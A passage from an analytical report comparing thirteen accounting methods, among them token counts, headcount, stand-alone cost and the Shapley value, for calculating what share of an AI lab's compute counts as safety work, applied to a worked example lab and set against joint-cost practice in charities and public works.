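In the middle column, only the direct-only share changes. The safety team still runs the research and the research still has a safety objective, so it is counted as before under the other keys. The direct-only key is therefore the most open to arguments about side benefits, even though it seems the hardest to dispute.

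Such arguments are likely to come up often. In estimating the effects of its proposals, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research on 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as using a further 5% for capability research. If the same ratio held for the example lab, its 60 direct units would advance capabilities as much as 12 units of capability research. Under a whole-run key, the lab can't just subtract those 12 units, because each run with a side benefit either stays in the direct safety count at full size or leaves it altogether.

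## What share results when joint runs are split by a measured proportion?

A lab can split a joint run in proportion to something it already records, such as tokens or researchers, instead of counting it whole. The table applies five ways of splitting joint runs to the example lab. Four use a measurement, and the fifth divides each run into equal halves.

| Key | Pretraining (300) | Post-training (200) | Dual-purpose research (60) | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
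|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of direct work | 40.9 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 136.4 | 13.6% |
| Tokens processed | 3 | 8 | 30 | 101 | 10.1% |
| Training examples | 3 | 30 | 30 | 123 | 12.3% |
| Research staff | 60 | 40 | 12 | 172 | 17.2% |
| Equal halves | 150 | 100 | 30 | 340 | 34.0% |

The middle columns show how many units of each joint run count as safety, and the totals also include the 60 units of direct safety compute.

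Charities face the same problem when a single letter both explains how to prevent a disease and asks for money, because the two parts share the postage. Charities would rather charge the postage to education than to fundraising, because rating agencies score them partly on the percentage of spending that goes to their programmes, as Journal of Accountancy's *How NFPs should allocate joint costs* (2014) explains.

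AICPA's *Proposed statement of position* (1993), a draft standard from the professional body of US accountants, suggests splitting a letter's joint cost by counting lines. If 45 of the letter's 100 lines serve the programme and 55 ask for money, the programme bears 45% of the joint cost. The draft also describes splitting the joint cost in proportion to direct costs. Neither the draft nor the final standard requires either method. *How To Report A Joint Activity* (Capin and Tanenbaum, 1998) reports that many observers wanted the final standard to require or prohibit certain methods, but that the committee thought no method was best in all circumstances.

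### Ratio of direct work

The example lab spends 60 units on direct safety work and 380 on direct capability work, so safety is 60/440, or 13.6%, of its direct work. This rule applies the same proportion to every joint run, which adds 76.4 of the 560 joint units to the safety count. The lab's total safety share is then 136.4 of 1,000 units, or 13.6%.

The share always equals the weight. Write C for direct capability compute and J for all joint compute, so that T = S + C + J. The weight is S / (S + C), and the formula for the share becomes:

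**share = [S + J × S / (S + C)] / T = [S × (S + C + J)] / [(S + C) × T] = S / (S + C)**

The middle step puts the two terms over a common denominator. The bracket (S + C + J) equals T, so they cancel and J disappears. A lab that uses this key therefore reports the same share as it would if it left joint runs out of the total. The proof assumes that all compute inside the boundary is direct safety, direct capability or joint. If the total also included compute used to serve customers, the share would be lower than S / (S + C).

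The share also stays the same in AICPA's own illustration. A charity spends $20,000 directly on its programme, $80,000 directly on fundraising and $40,000 on joint costs. The programme accounts for a fifth of the direct spending, so it gets a fifth of the joint costs, or $8,000. That brings it to $28,000 out of $140,000, which is still 20%.

So 56% of the example lab's compute does not affect the share. The lab could triple the safety data in its post-training run or delete it, and the share would stay at 13.6%. Moving work between direct and joint runs does change the share. If the lab moved 20 units of direct safety work into post-training, the share would fall to 40/420, or 9.5%. If it instead moved 100 units of capability research, the share would rise to 60/340, or 17.6%, without any additional safety work.

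The AICPA warns that the method can mislead when joint costs aren't incurred in the same proportion, and for the same reasons, as direct costs. Its example is an expensive booklet mailed with a cheap fundraising letter. Similarly, a single large capability experiment would lower the safety weight of post-training even though the post-training run itself hadn't changed.

### Tokens and training examples

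The tokens key counts 1% of pretraining, 4% of post-training and 50% of dual-purpose research as safety, which gives 60 + 3 + 8 + 30 = 101 units, or 10.1%. The examples key differs only in post-training, where it counts the same safety data as 15% instead of 4%. This gives 60 + 3 + 30 + 30 = 123 units, or 12.3%.

The safety examples make up a smaller share of tokens than of examples because they are shorter. Suppose a sample of 1,000 post-training examples contains 150 safety examples, averaging 425 tokens, and 850 others, averaging 1,800. The safety examples are 15% of the sample but contain only 63,750 of its 1,593,750 tokens, or 4%.

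Even tokens measure the chips' work imperfectly, because a token in a long text can take more work than a token in a short one. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean language model, reports that the model's predecessor, A.X K1, processed about 10,400 tokens a second when answering requests with inputs of 64,000 tokens, but about 9,100 with inputs of 120,000. If the same is true of training, short refusals use less than 4% of the compute.

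The token count also depends on the style of the safety data. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average of about 18 tokens for a set of plainly worded harmful requests and about 142 for a set disguised to get past a model's defences. A lab that replaced the plain requests with disguised ones would raise its safety share under the tokens key and leave it unchanged under the examples key.

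Safety's share of tokens also depends on changes to the other data. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared data for a version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, they removed the written-out reasoning from examples that had it, including science problems. This reduces the number of tokens but not the number of examples. If the example lab cut its 850 other examples to half their length, safety's share of the tokens would rise from 4% to 7.7% with no new refusals added.

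The reported share is easier to inflate under the examples key than under the tokens key. Suppose the lab raises safety prompts from 15% to 20% of its post-training examples by replacing some capability prompts, and keeps the run at 200 units. Under the examples key, the safety part of the run grows from 30 units to 40, and the reported share rises from 12.3% to 13.3% with no added compute. With the example lengths above, the same swap would raise the share under the tokens key by only about 0.3 points.

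Published recipes differ so much that the post-training figure could also be close to zero. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), for instance, lists 2,000 safety samples and 1.5 million maths samples.

Both keys also require someone to label each example. AICPA raises this difficulty for charities, whose letters can contain passages that don't clearly belong to either purpose. A lab has many such passages. The A.X K2 developers test their model on 836 questions about manufacturing, including 166 that have no valid answer, where the model should decline to guess. Training a model to admit that it can't answer makes it less likely to mislead an engineer. That sounds like safety, but it also makes the model a better product, so two careful people could reasonably label the same thousand examples differently.

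### Why counting data doesn't measure behaviour

The amount of safety data in a run is a poor guide to how much the run changed the model's behaviour, as the Olmo 3 scores suggested. Training for other skills can also make a model safer or more dangerous.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes training separate copies of one model on different skills. The starting model scored 52.8 on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests. Safety training raised the score to 99.7 with one selection of data and 92.8 with another, so a higher score means a safer model. Maths training lowered the score to 32.2 with one selection and raised it to 66.6 with another. If the maths data contained no safety examples, both keys would give those runs a weight of zero, whether they had made the model more or less safe.

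Measuring behaviour directly can also mislead. Training one version of the model to use software tools raised its HarmBench score to 89.1, but its score on a test of ordinary chat fell from 20.0 to 3.7. The model may have seemed safe largely because it had stopped giving useful answers of any kind.

The result can also depend on how people use the model. The A.X K2 developers tried 224 adversarial prompts in Korean, and the attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time when the model answered immediately and 33.9% when it reasoned first. The rates for its predecessor were 59.4% and 65.2%. The new model is clearly more resistant, by 47 percentage points when answering immediately and 31 when reasoning first, but the tests don't separate the effect of the safety data from that of everything else that changed between the two models. Anyone setting weights by behaviour would have to choose a test and a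 mode, then decide how many chip-hours to assign to each percentage point.

### Research staff

The staff key splits joint runs by the share of researchers who work on safety. In the example lab, 100 of the 500 researchers do, so 20% of the 560 joint units count as safety. The safety share of compute is then (60 + 112) / 1,000 = 17.2%.

Headcount is a normal basis for splitting some shared costs. For companies preparing separate accounts for part of their business, PwC suggests splitting employees' pay by headcount or time spent, and rent by floor space or usage. Each basis follows what drives the cost. Compute is more like rent than pay, because researchers differ widely in how many chips they use. In the example, direct safety runs take 0.6 units per safety researcher, and direct capability runs take 0.95 units per other researcher. Splitting joint runs by headcount ignores this difference.

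Headcount is attractive because outsiders can estimate it without access to a lab's logs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) gives such an estimate for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the full text of the column in Mint, the labs declined to provide staff numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to look for them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees.

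The count used a broad definition of safety work that included security and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also involved a search for people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Olson acknowledges that the count is rough and probably misses some people because it relies on public data.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic objected that its safety work is spread across teams, OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three gave its own figure, and xAI didn't respond.

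The objection that safety work is spread across teams has some merit. If each of the example lab's other 400 researchers spent a tenth of their time on safety, that would add the equivalent of 40 people. The weight would rise from 20% to 28%, and the safety share from 17.2% to 21.7%. PwC's alternative, splitting by time spent, would count this work, but the lab would have to keep timesheets, and the people filling them in would have to make the same judgment about mixed work that the key was meant to avoid. Still, if a lab calls an outside count too low and won't publish a better one, readers can't check the claim.

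The example lab's share would fall to 7.9% if the weight were 3.4%, the proportion from Glass.ai's count of all employees (373 of 11,000). Sales staff alone could account for much of the difference between the two kinds of headcount. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's job openings and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Openings show where the companies are growing rather than the makeup of their existing staff.

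Hiring other staff would lower a share based on all staff, even if no safety researcher left. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI plans to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. A safety team that stayed the same size would see its share of the staff fall by 44%. Counting only researchers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the example lab hired 300 more capability researchers and gave them no extra chips, its safety share would fall from 17.2% to 13.0%.

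### Equal halves

The last of these keys counts half of every joint run as safety, which gives 60 + 280 = 340 units, or 34.0%. It is the natural choice when the only thing known about a run is that it has two purposes. For dual-purpose research, it gives the same 30 units as the tokens and examples keys, because the worked example assumes that those experiments serve both purposes equally.

In pretraining, the lab picks only 1% of the documents for safety, but the key counts 150 units as safety. In such cases, AICPA's draft lets a charity charge all of a joint cost to the main activity if the other one is incidental, such as a line in a health leaflet that says where to send donations. If the example lab treated the safety purpose of pretraining as incidental, its safety share would fall from 34.0% to 19.0%. Under the tokens key, the same decision would lower the share only from 10.1% to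 9.8%.

The share also depends on how finely the lab divides its purposes. If it listed programming and general knowledge as separate purposes alongside safety, and split each joint run equally among the three, safety would get a third of each run instead of half, and the share would be 24.7%.

### Splitting by sales value

Businesses that make several products from one raw material often split the shared cost by what each product sells for. LibreTexts' *Appendix Joint Costs* gives the example of a sawmill that spends $250,000 turning logs into lumber. The mill produces 600,000 board feet of high-grade lumber, which sells for $240,000, and 200,000 board feet of lower-grade lumber, which sells for $60,000. If the cost is split by quantity, the lower grade is assigned 25%, or $62,500, and appears to lose $2,500. If the cost is split by sales value, the lower grade is assigned 20%, or $50,000,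 and makes a profit. The apparent loss is misleading because dropping the lower grade would reduce the mill's revenue by $60,000 without reducing its joint costs.

Splitting common costs by a measured proportion is standard in accounting. ACCA's *Process Costing* (2012), an article for accountancy students, gives market value and physical measurement as the bases for the split. Iowa State University also lists a refinement that subtracts the cost of any work a product needs after separation from its final price.

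A lab can't apply the sales-value method in the same way, because nobody buys a model's refusals separately from the model. If safety has a selling price of zero, the method assigns it none of the joint cost, and the safety share is 60 / 1,000 = 6.0%. Every joint run then has a weight of zero, as it does under the direct-only key, so the sales-value key doesn't count as another of the thirteen.

Customers arguably do pay for safety, though the bill doesn't list it separately. A bank might refuse to offer its customers a chatbot that people could manipulate into helping with fraud. The labs seem to think safety helps them sell. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an Anthropic job listing whose duties included telling businesses about the "transformative potential of safe AI". A job listing is only indirect evidence, and it doesn't show how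 much more, if any, customers pay for safety.

If customers would pay 10% less for the same model without its safety training, counting 10% of the shared runs as safety gives 60 + 56 = 116 units, or 11.6%. But customers would pay nothing for a model that refused harmful requests and could do nothing else, so by the same test capability accounts for 100% of the price, and the two shares add up to 110%. The sawmill doesn't have this problem because it can sell either grade of lumber without the other.

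## What share results when the split follows what each purpose would cost without the other?

A lab can estimate how much compute safety and capability would each have needed alone, even though it can't sell them separately. Four rules for splitting shared runs use such estimates.

| Key | Pretraining (300) | Post-training (200) | Dual-purpose research (60) | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
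|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 3 | 20 | 15 | 98 | 9.8% |
| Stand-alone cost | 240 | 90 | 50 | 440 | 44.0% |
| Shapley value | 121.5 | 55 | 32.5 | 269 | 26.9% |
| Proportional to stand-alone costs | 134.1 | 66.7 | 31.6 | 292.3 | 29.2% |

The totals again include the 60 units of direct safety compute.

All four keys start from the compute the lab saves by sharing runs. The saving is 237 units in pretraining, 70 in post-training (90 + 180 for separate runs, less 200 for the shared one) and 35 in dual-purpose research, or 342 in total. The keys differ only in how they divide those 342 units between safety and capability.

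### Incremental cost

Under the incremental key, the lab counts as safety only the compute it would save by dropping the safety purpose. This gives 60 + 3 + 20 + 15 = 98 units, or 9.8%. The other 522 joint units count as capability, because the lab would have used that much on those runs for capability alone. The whole saving from sharing runs therefore reduces the safety figure.

This is the right rule for a reader who wants to know how much extra compute a lab uses because it cares about safety. If the example lab dropped all its safety work and kept its models equally capable, it would free 98 units of compute.

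But the key measures the compute used for safety, not what that compute achieves. If the lab's engineers avoided the 12 units of repeat runs in post-training, the lab's total would fall to 988 units and its safety count to 86. The safety share would drop to 8.7%, even though the model would refuse the same requests as before.

The key also assumes that the lab wanted capability first and added safety afterwards. *Financial Cost Allocations* (Callen, 1977) illustrates why the order matters with two investment projects that would cost $1,000 and $500 separately but $1,484 together. An accountant who treats the smaller project as the addition charges $484 to it and $1,000 to the larger one. If the larger project is the addition instead, its charge is $984 and the smaller one's is $500. Callen considers the choice of order arbitrary.

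The choice isn't entirely arbitrary for a lab, because there can be evidence about whether it would have trained its models anyway to sell them.

### Stand-alone cost

Under the stand-alone key, the lab splits compute as if it had wanted safety first. It counts as safety all the compute it would have used for safety alone, and only the additional compute as capability. The safety count is 60 + 240 + 90 + 50 = 440 units, or 44.0%. Of the joint compute, 180 units count as capability: 60 in pretraining, 110 in post-training and 10 in dual-purpose research.

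This order is hard to believe for the example lab, which uses 350 units on research that serves only capability. That would be odd if capability were an afterthought. The key would suit a lab that did little direct capability work and used most of its compute on models its safety researchers had asked for.

A lab can't credit both purposes with the compute each would need on its own. For capability, this method gives 380 + 522 = 902 units, or 90.2%, so the two counts together would include 342 units twice.

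### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to the problem of order in 1953. His method calculates how much each participant in a joint project adds to the cost in every possible order of joining, then averages those amounts for each participant.

The two purposes can be added in only two orders. If the example lab first plans its post-training run for safety alone, the run takes 90 units, and adding capability brings the total to 200, so capability adds 110. If the lab starts with capability alone, the run takes 180 units, and adding safety brings the total to the same 200, so safety adds 20.

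| Order of planning | Counted as safety | Counted as capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 90 | 110 |
| Capability first | 20 | 180 |
| Average | 55 | 145 |

The Shapley value for safety is the average, 55 units. In pretraining it is (240 + 3) / 2 = 121.5, and in dual-purpose research it is (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5. Adding the direct runs brings the safety count to 269 units, or 26.9%.

A second calculation also gives safety 55 units. It starts by assigning each purpose the compute that it alone adds, which is 20 units for safety and 110 for capability. It then splits the remaining 70 of the 200 units equally, so safety gets 20 + 35 = 55.

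This works for any run with two purposes. Write s for the stand-alone cost of safety, c for the stand-alone cost of capability and t for the size of the run. The incremental cost of safety is t − c, and that of capability is t − s. Subtracting both from the run leaves:

**t − (t − c) − (t − s) = s + c − t**

This remainder is the same as the saving from sharing the run. Adding half of it to the increment for safety gives:

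**(t − c) + (s + c − t) / 2 = [s + (t − c)] / 2**

The right-hand side is the average of the stand-alone cost and the incremental cost of safety, which is the Shapley value.

Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, offers a more intuitive justification. He represents a cost-sharing problem as a set of facilities, each with its own users, and shows that splitting the facilities' costs equitably gives the Shapley value. In this representation, the post-training run would consist of 20 units that only safety needs, 110 that only capability needs and 70 that both need. Most people would split the last 70 equally, which is what the Shapley value does.

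The formal justification is a set of axioms, meaning conditions that a fair method should satisfy. Young sets out Shapley's proof that only one method satisfies all of them. Applied to a run, they are:

- Break-even: the lab assigns all of the run's compute, no more and no less.
- Symmetry: if two purposes have identical effects on cost, the lab assigns them equal amounts.
- Dummy: if a purpose never adds any compute, the lab assigns it none.
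- Additivity: if the lab divides the run's compute into categories and splits each one separately, the results add up to what it would get by splitting the whole run at once.

The post-training run shows how these conditions lead to 55. The run takes 90 units whenever the lab wants safety, plus 180 whenever it wants capability, minus 70 only when it wants both. Capability has no effect on the 90 units, so by the dummy axiom they all go to safety. The 180 go to capability for the same reason. The reduction of 70 depends equally on both purposes, so by symmetry each gets half of it. By additivity, the lab can add these pieces, which gives safety 90 − 35 = 55.

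Additivity also has the practical benefit that the Shapley share doesn't depend on how the lab divides its log, unlike the share under the explicit-safety-objective key. This holds as long as the lab's cost estimates for the parts add up to those for the whole.

Two other methods in Young's book also give safety 55 units. One is the nucleolus, the split that keeps every party as far as possible from the point where it would do better alone. With two parties, each party's share is the midpoint between its increment and its stand-alone cost. Civil engineers use the other, called separable costs remaining benefits, for reservoirs. They charge each purpose its increment and divide the rest in proportion to the gap between its stand-alone cost and its increment. In post-training that gap is 70 for both safety (90 − 20) and capability (180 − 110), so the rest splits equally.

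These methods agree when there are two purposes, but not when there are three. Young compares them using cost data, with an imaginary overrun added, from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that built dams for navigation, flood control and power. Navigation's share is $152.0 million under the Shapley value, $152.6 million under the engineers' method and $155.4 million under the nucleolus. The Shapley value also charges navigation and power together slightly more than a dam for just those two would have cost. A lab that listed product development as a third purpose of its joint runs would have to choose between the methods.

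### In proportion to stand-alone costs

The last rule splits each run in proportion to the compute each purpose would need on its own. Safety's part of post-training is 200 × 90 / (90 + 180) = 66.7 units. Its part of pretraining is 300 × 240 / 537 = 134.1 units, and its part of dual-purpose research is 60 × 50 / 95 = 31.6 units. The safety count is 292.3 units, or 29.2%.

The proportional key reduces both purposes' stand-alone costs by the same percentage, while the Shapley value reduces them by the same number of units. Sharing the post-training run cuts the total from 270 units to 200, or by 26%, so the proportional key takes 26% off each stand-alone cost. The Shapley value takes 35 units off each, which is 39% of safety's 90 but only 19% of capability's 180. Both are common ways to define an equal discount, and choosing between them changes the example lab's safety share by 2.3 points.

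Biddle and Steinberg, in their chapter of Young's book, trace the proportional method to the accounting researcher Shane Moriarity. He recommended it for firms whose divisions share a service, partly because no division pays more than it would have paid to get the service by itself. They also describe a case where the method goes wrong because two divisions end up subsidising a third. The third division has to spend $750 on its own processing to use the shared service, but its total bill is only $700. This can't happen with two purposes, as long as sharing the run saves compute.

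The method isn't additive, so the reported share depends slightly on whether the lab logs joint runs separately or together. If the example lab recorded its three joint runs as one, safety alone would need 380 units and capability alone would need 522, so the method would assign safety 560 × 380 / 902 = 235.9 units instead of 232.3. The reported safety share would rise from 29.2% to 29.6%.

The incremental, stand-alone and Shapley keys are all cases of one formula. Let p be the probability that the lab would have planned its joint runs for safety first. Then:

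**share = 9.8% + p × 34.2%**

The 34.2% is the total saving of 342 units divided by 1,000. In the formula, p is 0 under the incremental key, 1 under the stand-alone key and 0.5 under the Shapley value. A reader who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the lab put safety first would get a share of 13.2%. The proportional key doesn't fit this formula with a single p, because it divides the saving differently in each run.

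### Testing all thirteen keys

Incremental and stand-alone costs can also set limits for splitting rules that don't use them. Such a rule should assign each purpose at least its incremental cost in compute and at most its stand-alone cost.

Young traces the idea to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which a 1933 law required to divide the cost of its dams among their purposes. The economist Joseph Ransmeier argued that no purpose should bear more than the cost of building for that purpose alone at another site. Otherwise its users would have been better off without the joint project. The lower limit is the cost that a purpose adds to the project. If a purpose bears less than that, the others subsidize it.

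The limits still make sense for a safety share, even though a lab's safety team can't leave and build its own data centre. If a lab counts 100 units of post-training as safety when a separate safety run would have taken 90, it claims to have used more compute for safety than safety needed. If it counts 8 units when dropping safety would save 20, it leaves out compute that it used only because of safety. The limits on safety's share also limit capability's share. If a lab counts fewer than 20 of the 200 units as safety, it counts more than 180 as capability, which is more than a separate capability run would have taken.

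In the table, "low" marks a figure below the limits and "high" marks one above them.

| Key | Pretraining (3 to 240) | Post-training (20 to 90) | Dual-purpose research (15 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0, low | 0, low | 0, low |
| Owning team | 0, low | 0, low | 60, high |
| Explicit safety objective | 0, low | 200, high | 60, high |
| Any safety purpose | 300, high | 200, high | 60, high |
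| Ratio of direct work | 40.9 | 27.3 | 8.2, low |
| Tokens processed | 3 | 8, low | 30 |
| Training examples | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Research staff | 60 | 40 | 12, low |
| Equal halves | 150 | 100, high | 30 |
| Incremental cost | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Stand-alone cost | 240 | 90 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 121.5 | 55 | 32.5 |
| Proportional to stand-alone costs | 134.1 | 66.7 | 31.6 |

The training-examples key and the four cost-based keys pass on all three runs. The whole-run keys fail on every run because the limits never allow a weight of 0 or 1. The direct-only key therefore can't be used to estimate how much compute went to safety, though it still works as a deliberately low estimate.

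Some of the other failures are narrow and depend on weak inputs. The tokens key fails only because it leaves out the 12 units of repeat runs in post-training. Without those runs, the increment would be 8 units and the key would pass. The staff key falls 3 units below the lower limit for dual-purpose research.

The examples key uses no information about costs, so it passes partly by luck. Safety must make up at least 10% of the examples to reach the lower limit of 20 units in post-training. Tülu 3's fine-tuning and preference data would pass, but Olmo 3's would fail.

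A lab has to apply the test to each run separately, because errors can cancel out in the total. For the three joint runs combined, the limits are 38 and 380 units. The owning-team key counts 60 joint units as safety, so it would pass on the total even though it fails on every run. Only the direct-only and any-safety-purpose keys would fail on the total.

The five keys that pass the test still give safety shares from 9.8% to 44.0%. The incremental and stand-alone keys produce these two figures, which are the limits the test sets, so any key that passes must give a share between them. The test rules out shares near 6% or 62% but can't narrow the range further.

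### Can theory choose one?

In two studies published in 1969 and 1974, the accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued that every split is as justifiable as any other, because when several inputs work together to produce a result, no unique chain of cause and effect connects each input to its own part of the result. He called such allocations "incorrigible", which Callen explains as meaning that no fact about the outside world could verify or refute them. An auditor could check that post-training took 200 units, and could in principle train a safety-only model to check that safety alone would take 90. But no measurement would show how many of the 70 units saved by sharing the run belong to safety. Thomas accepted that an arbitrary allocation can still be useful for a specific purpose, and he called the amount by which a figure can vary with the choice of method its "range of ambiguity". Some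 practitioners have reached a similar view of their own work. *An application of game theory* describes an insurer with eleven allocation keys, whose accountants admitted that their methods were in some ways "completely arbitrary" and moved millions of Belgian francs by hand when a key seemed unfair.

Callen replies that if accountants agree on a few axioms much like Shapley's, only the Shapley value satisfies them, so the choice of method is no longer arbitrary. He concedes that his argument depends on that agreement, and that Thomas is probably right if no method is uniquely justifiable. So 26.9% is the example lab's share only for people who accept the axioms. Someone who is sure that the lab would have trained its models anyway has no reason to treat both orders of planning as equally likely. Young also describes a theorem that derives the nucleolus from a different set of axioms, and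 concludes that the best method depends on the context.

Eckel suggests another way to avoid Thomas's problem, by redefining the quantity so that only one method can produce it. A lab could define its safety share as the compute it would save by giving up safety, divided by its total compute. Then only the incremental key would be correct, and the share would be 9.8%. Readers could still object that they wanted a different measure, but they would know what the lab had reported.

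### Guesses about labs that don't exist

The main weakness of these keys is that stand-alone costs have to be estimated for hypothetical labs. If safety researchers needed only a model that took 60 units to train, instead of the assumed 240, the stand-alone key would assign 60 + 60 + 90 + 50 = 260 units to safety, and the safety share would fall from 44.0% to 26.0%. If they needed the full 300-unit model, the share would rise to 50.0%.

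| Stand-alone cost of safety in pretraining | Incremental | Stand-alone | Shapley | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.8% | 26.0% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| 240 | 9.8% | 44.0% | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 300 | 9.8% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 30.9% |

Only the pretraining figure changes in the table, but a model that took 60 units to pretrain would probably be smaller and so need less compute for post-training too. If this halved the 90 units for safety-only post-training, the safety share under the stand-alone key would fall further, from 26.0% to 21.5%.

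When safety research would need very little pretraining compute on its own, no key can pass the test. If safety researchers used a free public model, for example, the upper limit for pretraining would be 0 units and the lower limit 3. Separate runs would then take less compute than the shared one, so sharing would not save compute.

Stand-alone costs are easier to estimate for water projects than for AI labs. Young describes a study of 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that could share a water system. The researchers grouped the municipalities into six units and estimated the cost of supplying each possible combination of units, using the cheapest routes for pipes and pumping stations. The example lab has only two purposes, so it needs far fewer estimates, but nobody has a comparable way to work out what a frontier lab interested only in safety would build.

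The lab's own records are of little use for estimating these amounts. Biddle and Steinberg point out that a firm usually has accounts only for the combinations it has run, and that managers who supply the missing estimates may have reasons to misreport them. A lab that wanted a higher safety share could add 10 units to its estimate for safety-only pretraining, which would raise the share by 1 percentage point under the stand-alone key, 0.5 under the Shapley value and about 0.3 under the proportional key. The incremental share would stay at 9.8%.

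## How far apart are the thirteen answers, and what drives the gap?

The example lab has 1,000 units of development compute and 60 units of direct safety work under every key. The table ranks the resulting safety shares.

| Key | Safety share | Joint compute counted as safety | Safety share if pretraining counts as capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Incremental cost | 9.8% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
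| Tokens processed | 10.1% | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| Owning team | 12.0% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Training examples | 12.3% | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Ratio of direct work | 13.6% | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Research staff | 17.2% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Shapley value | 26.9% | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Proportional to stand-alone costs | 29.2% | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| Explicit safety objective | 32.0% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Equal halves | 34.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
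| Stand-alone cost | 44.0% | 67.9% | 20.0% |
| Any safety purpose | 62.0% | 100% | 32.0% |

The third column is the fraction of the 560 joint units that the lab counts as safety. In the last column, pretraining has a weight of zero and the other weights are unchanged.

The median share is 17.2%, but it isn't a best estimate because it depends on the choice of keys. Among the five keys that pass the cost test, the median is 26.9%.

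No key gives a result between 17.2% and 26.9%. Under the seven keys below that gap, the lab counts at most 60 of the 300 pretraining units as safety. Under five of the six keys above it, the lab counts at least 121. The sixth, the explicit-safety-objective key, reaches 32.0% through post-training instead. A target of 20%, the figure in a 2023 OpenAI pledge, falls inside the gap, so the example lab could truthfully say it had met or missed such a target, depending on the key.

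### The call for one-third

Some researchers have asked for more than 20%. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. *Time*, reporting on the first release, described the one-third share as something governments should ensure, which would make it closer to a legal requirement than an appeal.

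The example lab reaches the one-third target under three keys: equal halves, stand-alone cost and any safety purpose. If pretraining counts as capability, those shares fall to 19.0%, 20.0% and 32.0%, and no key reaches the target.

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to leave most of pretraining out of the safety share. They write that the open problems in safety, unlike those in capability, can't be solved simply by using more compute to train bigger models. They also say that some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in new situations, improve as models grow, so one could defend giving pretraining a small weight. But a lab that reached one-third by training an enormous model would not be doing what they asked for.

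Their list of work that counts as safety includes interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also robustness and reducing bias. A lab could argue that much of its post-training makes the model more robust, and they offer no rule for splitting work that serves both safety and capability. They also describe the one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Taken literally, that would leave another third of the budget for work that is neither, so they probably meant the comparison loosely. Because a budget includes salaries as well as chips, a lab could meet the target in money and miss it in compute, or the reverse.

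How much the lab would have to change also depends on the key. To reach a safety share of one-third by shifting compute from capability research to alignment research, it would have to move 273 of its 350 units of capability research under the direct-only key, 87 under the ratio of direct work, 64 under the Shapley value and none under equal halves.

### Why pretraining matters most

The formula for the safety share limits the gap to joint compute divided by total compute, which is 56 percentage points here. Each run contributes in proportion to its size, so raising the weight on pretraining by 0.1 adds 3 points to the safety share, while the same increase adds 2 points for post-training and 0.6 for dual-purpose research.

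The tokens key gives a safety share of 10.1% and the Shapley value gives 26.9%, a difference of 168 units of compute counted as safety. Pretraining accounts for 118.5 of these units, post-training for 47, and dual-purpose research for only 2.5. Disagreement between the safety and capability staff about the purpose of the reward model experiments could change the lab's share by at most 6 percentage points.

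If everyone agreed to count pretraining as capability, the range would shrink from 6.0–62.0% to 6.0–32.0%, a gap of 26 points. Agreeing on any other weight for pretraining would narrow the range by the same amount. With a weight of 0.5, for example, the share would run from 21.0% to 47.0%. A regulator that wanted comparable figures could therefore remove about half of the gap by fixing this one weight, even at an arbitrary value.

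Much of the remaining gap comes from the four whole-run keys. Without them, and with pretraining counted as capability, the shares range from 9.5% to 20.0%.

Pretraining matters this much only because the example lab spends 30% of its compute on it, including trial and failed runs. Suppose the lab treated only final runs as joint, and those runs took 10% of its compute, about the share Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024. With the same 3-to-2 ratio, pretraining would be 60 units and post-training 40, and the other 400 units from those two rows would become direct capability compute. Dual-purpose research, still at 60 units, would then matter as much as pretraining.

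In that version of the lab, the shares would run from 6.0% to 22.0%. If the cost estimates shrank in proportion to the runs, only the any-safety-purpose key would put the lab above 20%, and no key would come near one-third. A lab that does most of its work in separate experiments can change its reported share much less by choosing a different key.

### Changing the total

A lab can also change its safety share by changing which compute it counts, even if it keeps the same key. Under the direct-only key, the example lab's share is 6.0% of development compute. Suppose the lab also counts the compute that serves customers, and that this adds 1,000 units, in line with the roughly even split between development and serving that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. Suppose also that 80 of the added units run classifiers that detect misuse. Those 80 units are 4% of all compute, the same share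 as in Dean and Larsen's example.

| What the lab counts | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute only | 60 / 1,000 | 6.0% |
| All compute, classifiers not counted as safety | 60 / 2,000 | 3.0% |
| All compute, classifiers counted as safety | 140 / 2,000 | 7.0% |

A lab could, carelessly or deliberately, produce a fourth figure by counting the classifiers as safety while leaving customer service out of the total, which would give 140/1,000, or 14.0%. This calculation is wrong because the numerator includes compute that the denominator leaves out, but readers couldn't tell that from the percentage alone.

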